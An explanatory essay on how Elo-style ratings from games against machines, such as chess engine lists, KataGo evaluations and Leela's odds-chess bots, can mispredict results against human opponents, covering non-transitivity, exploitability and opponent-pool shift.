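# Why strength measured against machine opponents mispredicts performance against humans

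## How playing strength is measured, and what the number leaves out

Playing strength measures how well a player scores against opponents in a competitive game. It is based on tournament results for people and mostly on games against other programs for AI systems, since programs are cheap to run and don't get tired. Developers used this method for chess engines and poker bots and now use it for language-model agents, which they often test on a user simulator, a second language model that plays the customer.

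A rating based on games against machines can be accurate and still mispredict results against people. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go in 2022, plays far above the best human professionals. Yet in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that wins more than 97% of its games against KataGo but loses to human amateurs. A Go expert on their team then learned to beat KataGo using the same method without a computer's help.

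### An average over chosen opponents

The simplest definition of strength is a weighted average. List the opponents, fix the share of the games that each one plays, and write down the score the system can expect against each, counting a win as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0. Then:

V(system) = sum over opponents of (share of games × expected score)

The list and its shares make up the opponent pool. Only the expected scores depend on the system. The tester picks everything else, so a tester who picks differently will get a different V from the same program.

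Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, generalize this to any setting with several agents. Their formula is a weighted sum of an agent's expected reward over all possible line-ups of other agents, the environments, and the positions the agent can occupy in them. They deliberately leave the weights open, because they consider social intelligence a relative property that can't be measured until someone specifies the other agents. In their example from animal research, lions are good at predicting how a zebra will move but may do less well when they chase something else.

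### The Elo formula

Most published figures for playing strength are Elo ratings, a system Arpad Elo devised for chess players. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) notes that the system is still widely used, including to rate language models on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

The whole system rests on one axiom, which Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, sets out: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given expected share of the points. Quite a lot follows from that. Equal ratings must give one half, the expectations of the two players must add up to 1, and the curve has to flatten out at large differences because nobody can score more than 100%. The usual curve with these properties is:

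expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. After each game the rating moves by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the organisers choose. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), sets K at 40 for newcomers and at 10 for anyone who has reached 2400.

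The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding a thousand points to everybody's rating would not change any prediction. FIDE describes the scale in its regulations as "an arbitrary one". The developers of the chess engine Stockfish add that a rating needs an anchor, a player whose rating everyone accepts, and that ratings from different pools of opponents are hard to compare.

A less obvious limit is that many quite different tables of wins and losses produce identical Elo ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that when everyone plays everyone equally often, the ratings stop moving once each player's predicted results add up to the same total as their actual results, even if the predictions for individual opponents are wrong. An Elo rating is therefore the weighted average again, passed through a curve. It reliably forecasts a particular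 pairing only if skill runs along a single line, so that a player who is better against one opponent is better, by a consistent amount, against all of them.

Among human chess players, that seems to hold well enough for practical purposes. Regan calls the system "self-stabilizing and reasonably reliable for projections". Its known errors are small. For example, players rated 200 points above their opponents score a little under 75%.

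Even so, the choice of opponents can move a rating in official human chess. In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, then second in the world, gained nine points by winning all eleven of his games in weak tournaments. ChessBase's *FIDE changes rating regulations* (2025) reported that his strongest opponent was rated 2250. At that time FIDE treated any rating gap above 400 points as exactly 400. Its table gives the favourite an expected score of .92 for a 400-point gap, so with K at 10 each win earned him 0.8 points, however weak the opponent. Since October 2025 FIDE has used the true gap for players rated 2650 and above, and by its table such a player now gains nothing from beating someone rated more than 735 points lower.

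### Cycles, self-play and the best response

Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example of a game in which skill can't be measured on a single scale. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper and rock beats scissors, and results that form a cycle like this are called non-transitive. Suppose three players each stick to a different move and play each other equally often. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that all three end up with the same Elo rating, so the formula predicts an even game for every pair, even though the winner is certain each time.

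Suppose half the players in a rock-paper-scissors pool always play scissors, a quarter always play rock and a quarter always play paper. A rock player beats scissors, draws with rock and loses to paper, for an average score of 62.5%. A paper player averages 37.5%. The Elo formula turns those scores into a rating about 177 points higher for rock than for paper, even though rock always loses to paper. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (2019) uses the same example to explain why its experiments needed something other than Elo, because anyone can raise a rock player's rating by entering more scissors players in the tournament. In *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) prove more generally that when such cycles exist, long-run ratings depend on who plays whom.

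One could object that serious games are nothing like rock-paper-scissors. Some of them are, at least in part. Balduzzi and colleagues looked at two versions of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, one with a value network (which estimates who is winning) and one with a policy network (which proposes moves), along with an older program called Zen. The three formed a cycle, and Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings:

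| Pairing | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% |

*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites earlier work that found non-transitive results in records of human chess too, the game for which Elo designed the system. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) constructs three-player games with no such cycles and a clear order of merit, in which the ratings still rank the players in the wrong order.

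Cycles matter for training as much as for testing, because many of the strongest programs learn by self-play. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, define this as training in which an agent plays against copies or past versions of itself. In the basic form, each new version learns to beat the one before. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) points out that this assumes a version that beats its predecessor will also beat all the earlier ones. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors, where a learner that starts with rock will switch to paper, then scissors, then rock again, always beating its previous version without getting any stronger overall.

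A tester can also measure how badly such a learner does against the opponent that is hardest for it. That opponent plays the best response, which is the strategy that scores most against the learner's own. If two players are each playing a best response to the other, neither can gain by changing alone, and their strategies form a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play means playing an equilibrium strategy. A strategy's exploitability is the amount it loses to its best response, compared with perfect play.

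Suppose the loser of each round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner one coin. A player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability breaks even on average against everybody, so this player's exploitability is zero. A second player chooses rock 90% of the time and each of the other moves 5% of the time. The best response is always to play paper, which wins 90% of the rounds and loses 5%, so the second player's exploitability is 0.85 coins a round. Yet the two players break even on average against each other. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017), a paper on a poker program of that name, uses a similar pair to explain why it did not rely on matches between programs, because two players can get level results even when one is far more exploitable than the other.

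Nobody can compute exploitability exactly in a large game, because that requires searching the whole tree of possible play, and Go has roughly 10^170 positions at which a player must decide. Researchers can instead train an opponent against a frozen system, one whose strategy does not change while others play against it, and report how much that opponent wins. The true exploitability is at least that large. If the trained opponent wins nothing, the system may be sound, or the attack may have been poor.

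### One system, several scores

If a system plays 90% of its test games against program A and scores 95%, and plays the other 10% against program B and scores 90%, its overall score is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 90% = 94.5%. Under the Elo formula, that score corresponds to a rating about 494 points above the pool's.

Suppose people now play against the system. Most of them play like the programs in the test, in the same proportions, but 20% have learned a strategy that holds the system to 10%. Its overall score becomes 0.8 × 94.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 77.6%, which puts it about 216 Elo points above the new pool, even though neither the system nor its results against the test opponents have changed. The drop is large under either conversion. It is 278 points by the formula and closer to 240 by FIDE's table, which gives fewer points for very high scores.

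Any such difference between the opponents in the test and those met in use is an opponent-pool shift. It matters a good deal whether the shift changes the opponents' shares or adds a new opponent. If A and B swap shares, the score goes from 94.5% to 90.5%. No change in shares can push it below 90%, the result against B, and the tester could have read that floor off the original table. The learned strategy was not in the table, so the 10% score against it could as well have been 50% or zero, and the tester could not have found out which by playing more games against A and B.

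Better statistics can help set the shares. Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which treats the table of results as a game in which each side picks a competitor to field, and takes the shares from that game's equilibrium. Entering two hundred copies of a weak opponent then changes nothing, which solves the problem of the padded rock-paper-scissors tournament. The method does not help with the 20%, because it can only weigh opponents already on the list.

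A test can also understate a system's strength. Suppose a cautious tester fills a fifth of the pool with purpose-built attackers, and the system scores 77.6%. If its users never come across the attack, it will score 94.5% against them, and the test will have understated its strength by about 17 percentage points. People may also play worse than the programs in the pool, in which case a system can do better against them than its record suggests. We therefore can't tell whether a score is too high or too low just from knowing that the opponents will change.

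Which figure to use also depends on what the score is for. The average measures typical results over many games, so it is the right figure when opponents arrive more or less at random and no single loss matters much. The worst case is more useful when opponents can pick their strategy, share it and use it again. In the example, the system averages 77.6% over the new pool but scores 10% against an opponent who knows the strategy.

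But the worst case alone is a poor summary of playing strength. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) compare a strong chess program that loses to one particularly clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both lose every game to their best response, so both are as exploitable as possible, but no one would call them equally good. They suggest also recording how hard the winning strategy is to find, for instance by the amount of training an attacker needs. In the worked example, the figure of 20% depends on that difficulty. If the strategy took years of study, only 1% of opponents might learn it, and the score would still be 93.7%.

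## Chess ratings built from engine games and the human scale

Hobbyists have rated chess engines against one another since the 1980s, and their lists use the same kind of four-digit numbers as FIDE's ratings for people. In December 1999 the engine Chess Tiger was rated 2696 on the best-established of these lists, run by the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF). Only 11 people had a higher FIDE rating. In *Chess Tiger*, a post on a forum for engine enthusiasts, Laight (1999) asked whether that could possibly be correct.

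### No zero point, and points of uncertain size

Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, said that if monkeys played chess only against other monkeys, some of them could easily have ratings over 2800. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so games within a closed pool determine the gaps between its members' ratings but not how high the ratings are overall. Only games between engines and people can show how many points to add to or subtract from every engine's rating to put it on the human scale.

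The gaps between ratings can also be wrong. Tomic (2000), in *How Should SSDF Recalibrate*, argued that the Swedish ratings were too high for the top programs and too low for the bottom ones. Programs of the time had much the same strengths (short-range tactics, prepared openings) and the same weaknesses (strategy, long-range plans). People differ from each other in more ways, so Tomic expected a given improvement to produce a bigger gap between two programs than between two people.

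In *Physical Strength and Chess Expertise*, the statistician Jeff Sonas (2003) gave the example of an engine that searches 17 moves deep, which has a big advantage over one that searches 15 because it finds everything the other engine finds and more. The two extra moves matter much less against a person, who isn't calculating nearly that far ahead. Developers could also buy older programs, play thousands of games against them and look for holes in their prepared openings. This gained a new engine plenty of rating points against the old ones but probably few against people.

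Tomic's remedy was to shrink the gaps between ratings. The usual formula uses a constant of 400, which turns a 76% score into a lead of 200 points. With a constant of 300, the same score gives a lead of 150. To choose the constant, testers need games between people and engines at both ends of the list, because games against engines of one strength can set the list's overall level but not the spacing between ratings.

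An engine's rating also depends on which people it plays. In 2003 the engine Shredder scored 8½ out of 10 in both the grandmaster section and the weaker section of a tournament in Argentina, results that corresponded to ratings of about 2740 and 2620 respectively. Sonas (2003), in *Computers vs computers and humans*, suspected that engines do worse than expected against people rated more than 100 points below them. Donninger (2003), a statistician who had written a rival engine, replied in *Does Kasparov play 2800 Elo against a computer?* that the Elo model overrates the favourite in any lopsided pairing. He thought Shredder had simply met weaker opponents. Either way, anchoring a rating list on weak human players will place the engines lower than anchoring it on strong ones.

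### The Swedish list and its corrections

The SSDF, founded in 1984, plays its games at tournament speed, with two hours for the first 40 moves. It wanted the general level of its list to be realistic for people too, so it used tournament games against Swedish players to set that level. Chess Programming Wiki's *SSDF* records the corrections that followed:

| Year | Points taken off the list |
|---|---|
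| 1985 | 49, then another 23 |
| 1986 | 17 to 22 |
| 1987 | about 3 |
| 1988 | about 18 |
| 1989 | about 70 |
| 2000 | 100 |

All of them were downward, and they total about 280 points. Under the Elo formula, a player with a lead of that size is expected to score 83%, compared with 50% in an even match.

Thoralf Karlsson, the SSDF's chairman, explained the last correction in a statement that Sonas reproduces. The list's level had not changed since the summer of 1991 and was based on 337 games against Swedish players between 1987 and 1991. The SSDF had sometimes discarded older games because it believed people were getting better at exploiting the programs' weaknesses, and it had not managed to arrange new games against people for years. The newest engines' ratings therefore depended on a long chain of engine games leading back to machines about a decade old. When Karlsson compared the list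 with recent games between engines and people with international ratings, the list was about 100 points too high.

Sonas estimates that the comparison used about 100 games, against people with an average rating below 2400. By Donninger's rule of thumb, a rating has an uncertainty of about ±10 points after 1,000 games, or roughly ±30 points after 100. An error of 100 points is too large to be due to chance. The corrections of 3 and 18 points could easily be noise, unless they were based on far more games than the 337 used to set the level in 1991.

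Karlsson wrote that the SSDF did not know the cause. He listed three candidates, which might have acted in combination: differences between Swedish and international ratings, people learning how to play against computers, and a "spreading effect" in a list made from engine games. Only the spreading effect would be a fault of engine-only testing itself. The correction could not show which cause was responsible, because subtracting 100 points from every engine's rating left the gaps between engines unchanged. If Tomic was right that the weakest programs were already rated too low, the correction made their ratings less accurate.

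Sonas's figures give some evidence of stretching. He estimated that the top of the Swedish list rose by about 70 points a year. Against people, the top engines performed at 2444 in 1995–1997, 2647 in 1998–2000 and 2709 in 2001–2003, a gain of about 265 points in six years, or 44 a year. The comparison is rough because the mix of human opponents changed over the period.

None of this counts against the order of the engines on the list, which Sonas considered accurate. The SSDF also had a reasonable defence of the level of the ratings, at least for the engines of the mid-1990s. It cited several hundred serious games against people in a passage that Laight quotes from its website. It firmly believed that a computer with enough games against Swedes would end up close to its listed rating, and it noted that the list agreed fairly well with the results of a yearly tournament in the Netherlands.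 Silver (1999) also defended the list in *SSDF ratings are 100% accurate*, arguing that the ratings could not be inflated because they were not comparable with human ratings at all. He was right about the formula, but his argument gives up the comparison that the SSDF had been trying to make.

### The Aegon tournaments and anti-computer chess

The Dutch tournament was Aegon, named after the insurance company that sponsored it in The Hague from 1986 to 1997. Every game paired a person with a program, and the people ranged from amateurs to grandmasters. In 1989, the humans outscored the machines by more than two to one, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Aegon 1989*. The machines first won overall at a later tournament with 32 players a side, by 98½ to 93½, according to The Independent's *Chess* column. They won again in 1996, by 162½ to 137½, and in 1997, by 151½ to 148½.

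People still had the best individual scores. Grandmasters John Nunn and David Bronstein shared first place in the year the machines first won. The Chesspedia records that Yasser Seirawan won all his games in 1996. Yona Kosashvili won all six of his in 1997, playing what The Independent called "no-risk anti-computer chess".

A player with an expected score of 76% will win six games in a row about 19% of the time if we ignore draws, so a perfect score over six games doesn't require a special style. Aegon was also a relaxed event. In a newsgroup exchange (miK and Mader, 1997), Andreas Mader passed on a participant's remark that many of the humans chatted with the programs' operators during play. The participant, a computer expert rated about 2200, had scored 1½ out of 6 and was pleased with it. Part of the agreement between Aegon and the Swedish list may therefore have come from people playing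 below their usual strength.

The case for anti-computer chess rests more on how engines of that period worked. An engine searched the possible moves to a limited depth, then scored each final position mostly by adding up piece values. Regan gives typical values of 3 to 3.5 pawns for a knight or bishop and about 5 for a rook. A slow attack could lie beyond this depth, called the search horizon, so that the engine responded only when it was too late to defend. The scoring also went wrong in closed positions, where both sides' pawns lock together across the board. A rook stuck behind its own pawns may be useless there, but the engine still counted it as an advantage of several pawns.

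Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, described a 2004 game against the engine Fritz 7 in which he blundered once and lost two rooks for two lesser pieces. Fritz 7 did not stop him from blocking the whole board, and the game ended in a draw on move 192. He later gave a position from this game to Fritz 9 at full strength. After fifteen minutes it still showed an advantage of 2.6 pawns, although White had no way to get the rooks into play.

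Engines also repeated their mistakes because they did not change between games. An extreme case is Micro-Max, a tiny program rated about 1900 by the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), a testing group. It often gives the same reply to the same move, so Laskos (2020), in *Vintage .... Rating List Winboard from June 1999 (16:42)*, could beat it by replaying the start of an earlier win. He estimated its strength against people at no more than 1500.

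### Nakamura against Rybka

The best-known game of anti-computer chess is Hikaru Nakamura's 2008 win over Rybka, then the top engine. Each side had three minutes for the whole game. Copeland describes the game in *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*. Rybka began with the Grob, a poor opening, and Nakamura, playing Black, made no attempt to punish it. He let the engine push its pawns forward and gain space until the position was completely blocked. He then gave up both his rooks for lesser pieces. Rybka was now well ahead on material, but its pieces could not get through.

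In chess, either player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Engines score a draw as zero. Since Rybka's evaluation was well above zero, even a bad pawn move scored better than letting the count run out. Just before a draw could be claimed, Rybka opened the position with a pawn move, which Copeland considers a serious error. Very short of time, it then missed a fortress, a setup the opponent can't penetrate, and Nakamura broke through. He promoted most of his pawns to bishops instead of queens and gave checkmate on move 271.

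People who followed engines closely already knew about this flaw. The Chess.com article *what a way to win* describes a game between the engines Rybka and Zappa in which Zappa had a safe position but no chance of winning. Zappa's operator turned down a draw because he knew Rybka would give away a pawn to avoid the 50-move rule.

Nakamura's win shows that the weakness was real, but it was one fast game by a well-practised specialist. Mackenzie's article, written that February, describes Nakamura, then rated 3300 on an online server, mostly drawing against an engine rated 3600 there. Under the rating formula, a 300-point lead gives the engine an expected score of 85%, so each draw raised Nakamura's rating.

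In 2008, people did badly against Rybka at slower speeds. In January it played eight games against the grandmaster Joel Benjamin, under rules that counted a draw as a win for him. Rybka won six and drew two, according to *Rybka vs GM Joel Benjamin 2008 Draw Odds Match* (Banks, modolief and Kaufman, 2022). In September Vadim Milov, then 28th in the world, drew one game and lost one with White at equal material. Kaufman, who worked on the engine, wrote in *The Milov vs. Rybka Handicap Match* (2008) that Rybka still needed to do more to avoid blocked positions, but he doubted that anyone could score more than about 30% against it with White, however long they prepared.

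### Engines that no longer lose to people

Five years earlier, in October 2003, *Man vs Machine* (Sonas, 2003) reported seven drawn matches in a row between engines and people rated 2700 or more. The top rating on the Swedish list had passed 2800 three months before, but Sonas concluded that computers would not inevitably pull ahead of the best players.

The rising engine ratings turned out to be the better guide. In 2005 Hydra, which IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* describes as a cluster of 64 computers, beat Michael Adams by 5½ to ½. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. These were the last serious matches at equal material between an engine and a player of that rank. Under the formula, the two scores correspond to rating leads of 417 and 120 points, but six games are far too few to estimate either lead precisely.

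The gap has grown enormously since then. *Can A GM And Rybka Beat Stockfish?*, written by a grandmaster before playing Stockfish 5, predicted that even Magnus Carlsen would have no chance in a short match against a top engine. By 2022 Stockfish could start without a knight and still score 29% in 1,000 fast games against a Rybka version from around the time of the Benjamin match, running on a single processor thread. Humans can no longer win at equal material with any style of play, including closed positions, and games are competitive only when an engine such as Leela starts with fewer pieces.

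An engine list therefore predicts the winner of any match between a top engine and a person, but its ratings may not predict the score. ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* notes that the ratings come only from games between computers. In the 2020 discussion with Laskos, Kaufman pointed out that no engine has a recorded game against anyone rated much above 2800. By the formula, an engine rated 3200 should score 91% against a 2800 player, and he asked how anyone would know whether it did.

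In 2008 Kaufman thought that engine lists might overstate rating differences by about 25%, so that Rybka's 3200 meant roughly 3100 on the human scale. By 2020 he suspected that this came from FIDE's old minimum rating of 2200, which had compressed human ratings until FIDE lowered it. Laskos still believed that engine lists overstated differences at the top, but he estimated that they understated them lower down, where a gap of 300 points on the CCRL list corresponded to about 500 FIDE points. Ratings also differ between engine lists. A forum post in *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?* puts many engines of strong amateur level 200 to 250 points higher on the CCRL list than on another list, because the two use different rating software.

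Disagreements over how to convert engine ratings to the human scale hardly matter for predicting the winner. One rule of thumb, from the thread *a direct comparison of FIDE and CCRL rating systems*, is that the FIDE rating equals 0.70 times the CCRL rating plus 840, which converts an engine's 3500 to 3290. Against a person rated 2800, the Elo formula gives the engine 98% of the points at 3500 and 94% at 3290. The engine should win the match either way, but the person's expected share of the points is about three times as large at the lower rating, and there are no games to show which figure is closer.

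## Odds chess: engines that do worse by assuming a perfect opponent

In odds chess, the stronger side starts without one or more pieces. Joshi (2025) writes in *Search-contempt* that before 2023 even the best engines could not consistently beat players with FIDE ratings above 2000 in odds games. Since then, volunteers have adapted Leela Chess Zero (Leela), a free engine based on DeepMind's published work on AlphaZero, so that it can start without a knight and still beat grandmasters. They did this mainly by changing what the engine assumes about its opponent's replies.

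### When every move loses

An engine normally chooses its move by assuming the opponent will find the best reply. This works well from an equal position, because a move that survives the best reply will survive all the others too. But when the engine starts a knight down, every move almost certainly loses against perfect play. The engine still scores the moves slightly differently, but those scores are a poor guide to which positions a person would find difficult.

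An ordinary engine assumes a perfect opponent, so it has little reason to keep pieces on the board when it gives odds. Yet every even exchange makes the missing piece matter more. Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs Leela's odds bots on the chess site Lichess, points out in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) that it is better to be behind 9 to 8 in material than 5 to 4. Exchanges also remove the complications in which a person might go wrong.

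The same problem comes up with single moves. In *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024), Kaufman discusses a position in which Black could either give up a rook or allow a checkmate that began with a sacrifice. Both moves lose against perfect play. He preferred to allow the checkmate because even a grandmaster might miss it, whereas giving up the rook was like resigning. He wrote that when two moves are equally good in theory, the better one has the higher expected result, which may depend on the opponent.

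### Contempt and networks trained for odds

The volunteers began with a setting called contempt. Leela's neural network estimates the chances of a win, draw and loss in each position, and contempt adjusts those estimates for a stated difference in the players' strength. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler* that a user can specify an opponent who is, say, 400 points weaker and ask for the opening moves with the best winning chances. The engine then looks for sharper play.

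Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) suggested a rating difference of 250 points for knight odds. The first public knight-odds bot, announced that November in Leela Chess Zero's *Play with knight odds against Lc0 on lichess* (2023), used 500, with the engine at 3300 and the person at 2800.

Contempt changed how the engine valued positions but not the network's initial estimates of which moves to examine, so it needed a search of at least 10,000 positions to work as intended. It also worked less well with more pieces missing. According to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024), the network seemed to play as if missing bishops were still on the board, and it neglected the pawn weaknesses their absence caused. The developers also found that the best contempt settings hardly changed with the size of the handicap, and concluded that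 getting a reasonable opening and avoiding forced exchanges mattered most.

In 2024 the team switched to networks trained specifically for odds. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they further trained existing Leela networks on knight-odds games between the contempt version and an engine that imitated strong human play. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated many of the later training games, explains in Kaufman's discussion thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the two sides never swap colours, so the network learns odds play for one colour and human play for the other. The search can then look for moves that people are likely to answer badly.

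The resulting networks are of little use for anything else. In *LeelaQueenOdds*, notune warns that the queen-odds network rates its starting position as completely equal, even though its own queen is missing. That rating is badly wrong as a judgement of the position, but it can fairly predict the result against the kind of player the network learned from.

### Freezing the opponent's replies

The new networks still had a strange weakness, which was that they got worse if they searched for too long. Operators had to limit them to about 800 visits per move at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds. (A visit is one position examined.)

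The cause lies in how Leela searches. In each position, every new visit goes to the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the average result of earlier visits to the move, for the player making it. P is the probability the network initially assigned to the move, n is the move's number of visits, N is the total number of visits for all moves in the position, and c is a constant. As a move collects visits, its second term shrinks, so the search relies more and more on Q. On the opponent's turns, a long search therefore concentrates on the opponent's best replies, including ones a person would probably miss, and the odds network's forecast of human mistakes counts for less and less.

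Joshi's search-contempt changes only how the engine searches positions where the opponent is to move. In each of these positions, the search works normally until it reaches a set number of visits. It then freezes the share of visits each reply has received and distributes all later visits at random in those proportions. Joshi explains in *Search-contempt implementation of Leela Chess Zero* that one can think of the limit as the most positions the opponent will search, so a stronger opponent calls for a higher limit.

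Suppose Leela has a quiet move with an expected score of 30% whatever the reply. It could instead set a trap that scores 90% if the opponent makes a natural capture and 10% if the opponent finds the right retreat. The limit is 40 visits, the value notune recommends when Leela plays White at queen odds. If 30 of those visits go to the capture, it keeps 75% of the visits from then on, so the trap is worth 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70%, and Leela sets it. An ordinary search would gradually shift its visits to the retreat, and the trap's value would fall towards 10%, so Leela would play the quiet move. Setting the trap is the right decision if more than a quarter of opponents would fall for it.

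Joshi compared the two kinds of search at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Visits per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.43% | 36.76% |
| 800 | 35.25% | 57.81% |
| 20,000 | 25.40% | 81.73% |

When the engine went from 800 to 20,000 visits, it lost nearly ten percentage points with ordinary search but gained almost 24 with search-contempt.

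Joshi doesn't name the opponent or give the number of games, which makes the table less useful. A likely candidate is Maia 2200, a network trained on human games, because notune used it to test the queen-odds network. The opponent's identity matters because a win rate of 82% against an imitation of a strong amateur is a very different achievement from 82% against a full-strength engine.

Joshi reports that the odds bots gained about 150 Elo points against humans online after adopting search-contempt, but he doesn't explain how he arrived at the figure. An earlier draft, also titled *Search-contempt* and posted under the name amjshl, gave a range of 100 to 200. If we treat the win rates in the table as scores, the best result with search-contempt is about 366 Elo points higher than the best with ordinary search. The bots therefore improved against both the test opponent and humans, but the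 test results probably overstate the gain against humans. The comparison is rough because the online figure covers bots at several handicaps, while the table covers only queen odds.

Search-contempt can also choose bad moves. In Joshi's example, Leela played itself at equal material with the limit set to five visits. In a balanced position, the engine advanced a pawn instead of making a rook move that would have kept the game level. The resulting position looked about even at a glance, but it was worth −0.82 on a scale where −1 is a certain loss. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, an article on Lichess, compares this style to giving up random play in rock-paper-scissors to exploit an opponent's habits, which makes the player exploitable too. Leela risks little by playing this way at queen odds, because the position is already lost against perfect play, but it risks much more once it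 has caught up. The developers have since made the bots search more positions when the game is no longer objectively lost.

### Results against people

The main results are below. A time control of 3+2 means three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds per move.

| Opponent | Leela's version | Handicap and time | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Contempt | Knight, mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 | 30% |
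| Aleksandr Lenderman, 2024 | Odds network | Knight, 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Odds network | Knight, mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 | 68% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, May 2025 | Search-contempt added | Knight, 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Hikaru Nakamura, mid-2025 | Search-contempt added | Rook, 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Jerusalem event, November 2025 | Search-contempt added | Rook, 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |

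The best earlier record at knight odds belonged to another engine, Komodo Dragon. According to Marcogio9, it won three games, drew eight and lost ten across three matches against grandmasters, a score of 33%. Leela's 83% against Lenderman is much higher, but the grandmasters were different and the Lenderman match was unofficial.

The matches with Navara and Liang make a better comparison. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) describes the two men as almost identically rated, and both played some games at the same handicap and a 3+2 time control. In those games, Navara scored 4½ out of 6 against the contempt version, and Liang scored 2 out of 10 against the odds network. Sixteen games with two players can't measure the improvement precisely, but the difference is large.

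The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reported that Nakamura lost his knight-odds match 14–2. This was a good result by comparison with his peers. Kaufman's *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025) reported that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version of the engine, without a win. Nakamura expected rook odds to help him far more than they did. He lost the rook-odds match 9½–4½, although he had White in eight of the fourteen games.

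The conditions were much more favourable to the humans in Jerusalem. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports 31 rook-odds games against players rated from 1900 to 2463, who had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed. Wins and draws earned the players prize money. Leela's score corresponded to a rating of 2321, slightly above the 2300 that FIDE requires for its Master title. Nobody beat Leela with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess, which measures accuracy by comparing a player's moves with Stockfish's, and some people lost with as much as 92%.

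In a public challenge in early 2026, Leela gave a still larger handicap, playing without its queen against opponents who were missing one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a FIDE blitz rating above 2700, did so, with a total score of 20–14. The next best player, Felix Xie, lost 32–25 at the same speed.

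### Time, practice and the choice of opponents

All these results depend heavily on the time control. Extra time helps the person much more than the engine, which usually moves quickly anyway. In early 2024 the contempt version played about 180 games at one minute plus one second per move, winning 178 and drawing two, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess*. In longer games the same bot performed at about 2630 on the FIDE scale, so only very strong grandmasters could compete with it. Kaufman thought Nakamura would have been about even at knight odds with ten minutes plus five seconds per move.

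The Jerusalem report estimates the size of the effect. At 3+2, Leela's rook-odds results against the world's top 50 gave it a performance rating of 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Some of that gap comes from the difference in opponents, since Leela performed at 2417 against the titled players in Jerusalem, which reduces the gap to about 490. Most of the rook-odds players in Jerusalem were between 12 and 23 years old and may have been stronger than their ratings. If so, Leela's true performance there was higher and the gap is smaller still.

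Leela did worse against the weaker players because it assumes an opponent strong enough to score 50% at the given odds, so it often allows a draw by repetition when it is still well behind. Weaker players accept the draw, while stronger ones play on and often lose. An engine that assumes perfect play underestimates its chances against everyone, and one that always assumes master-level play still underestimates its chances against amateurs.

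Players' results also depend on practice. Xiong had a losing record on his first day and said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds bot had helped. The players had gained experience at faster speeds before most of the slower games in the challenge, so their better results at the slower speed reflect practice as well as extra time.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an analysis of online Lichess games, suggests that players who start winning consistently stop playing or choose a smaller advantage, while those who keep losing stay interested. Players also tend to copy Leela's fast pace, and one commenter admitted to resigning early because the games were unrated. These behaviours would make the bots look stronger than they are, so the 150-point figure is less reliable than the organised match results.

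### Which machines make good test opponents

At equal material, assuming best replies makes an engine stronger, and engine matches reward it. Before 2023, engines already calculated well enough to do much better in odds games against people than they did, but they still assumed best replies, which was the wrong setting for opponents who make mistakes. Their results therefore made it look as if no engine could give a grandmaster a knight.

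Machines can still be useful test opponents. After Nakamura's rook-odds match, a forum member suggested that Leela's tricky style worked well against humans but probably not against other engines. Kaufman disagreed. In his team's tests, the odds bots did far better than any normal engine at giving odds to a network trained on human games. He thought they were also clearly better against traditional engines, though by a smaller margin, but he gave no figures. He saw little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and to a human-like bot of the same strength.

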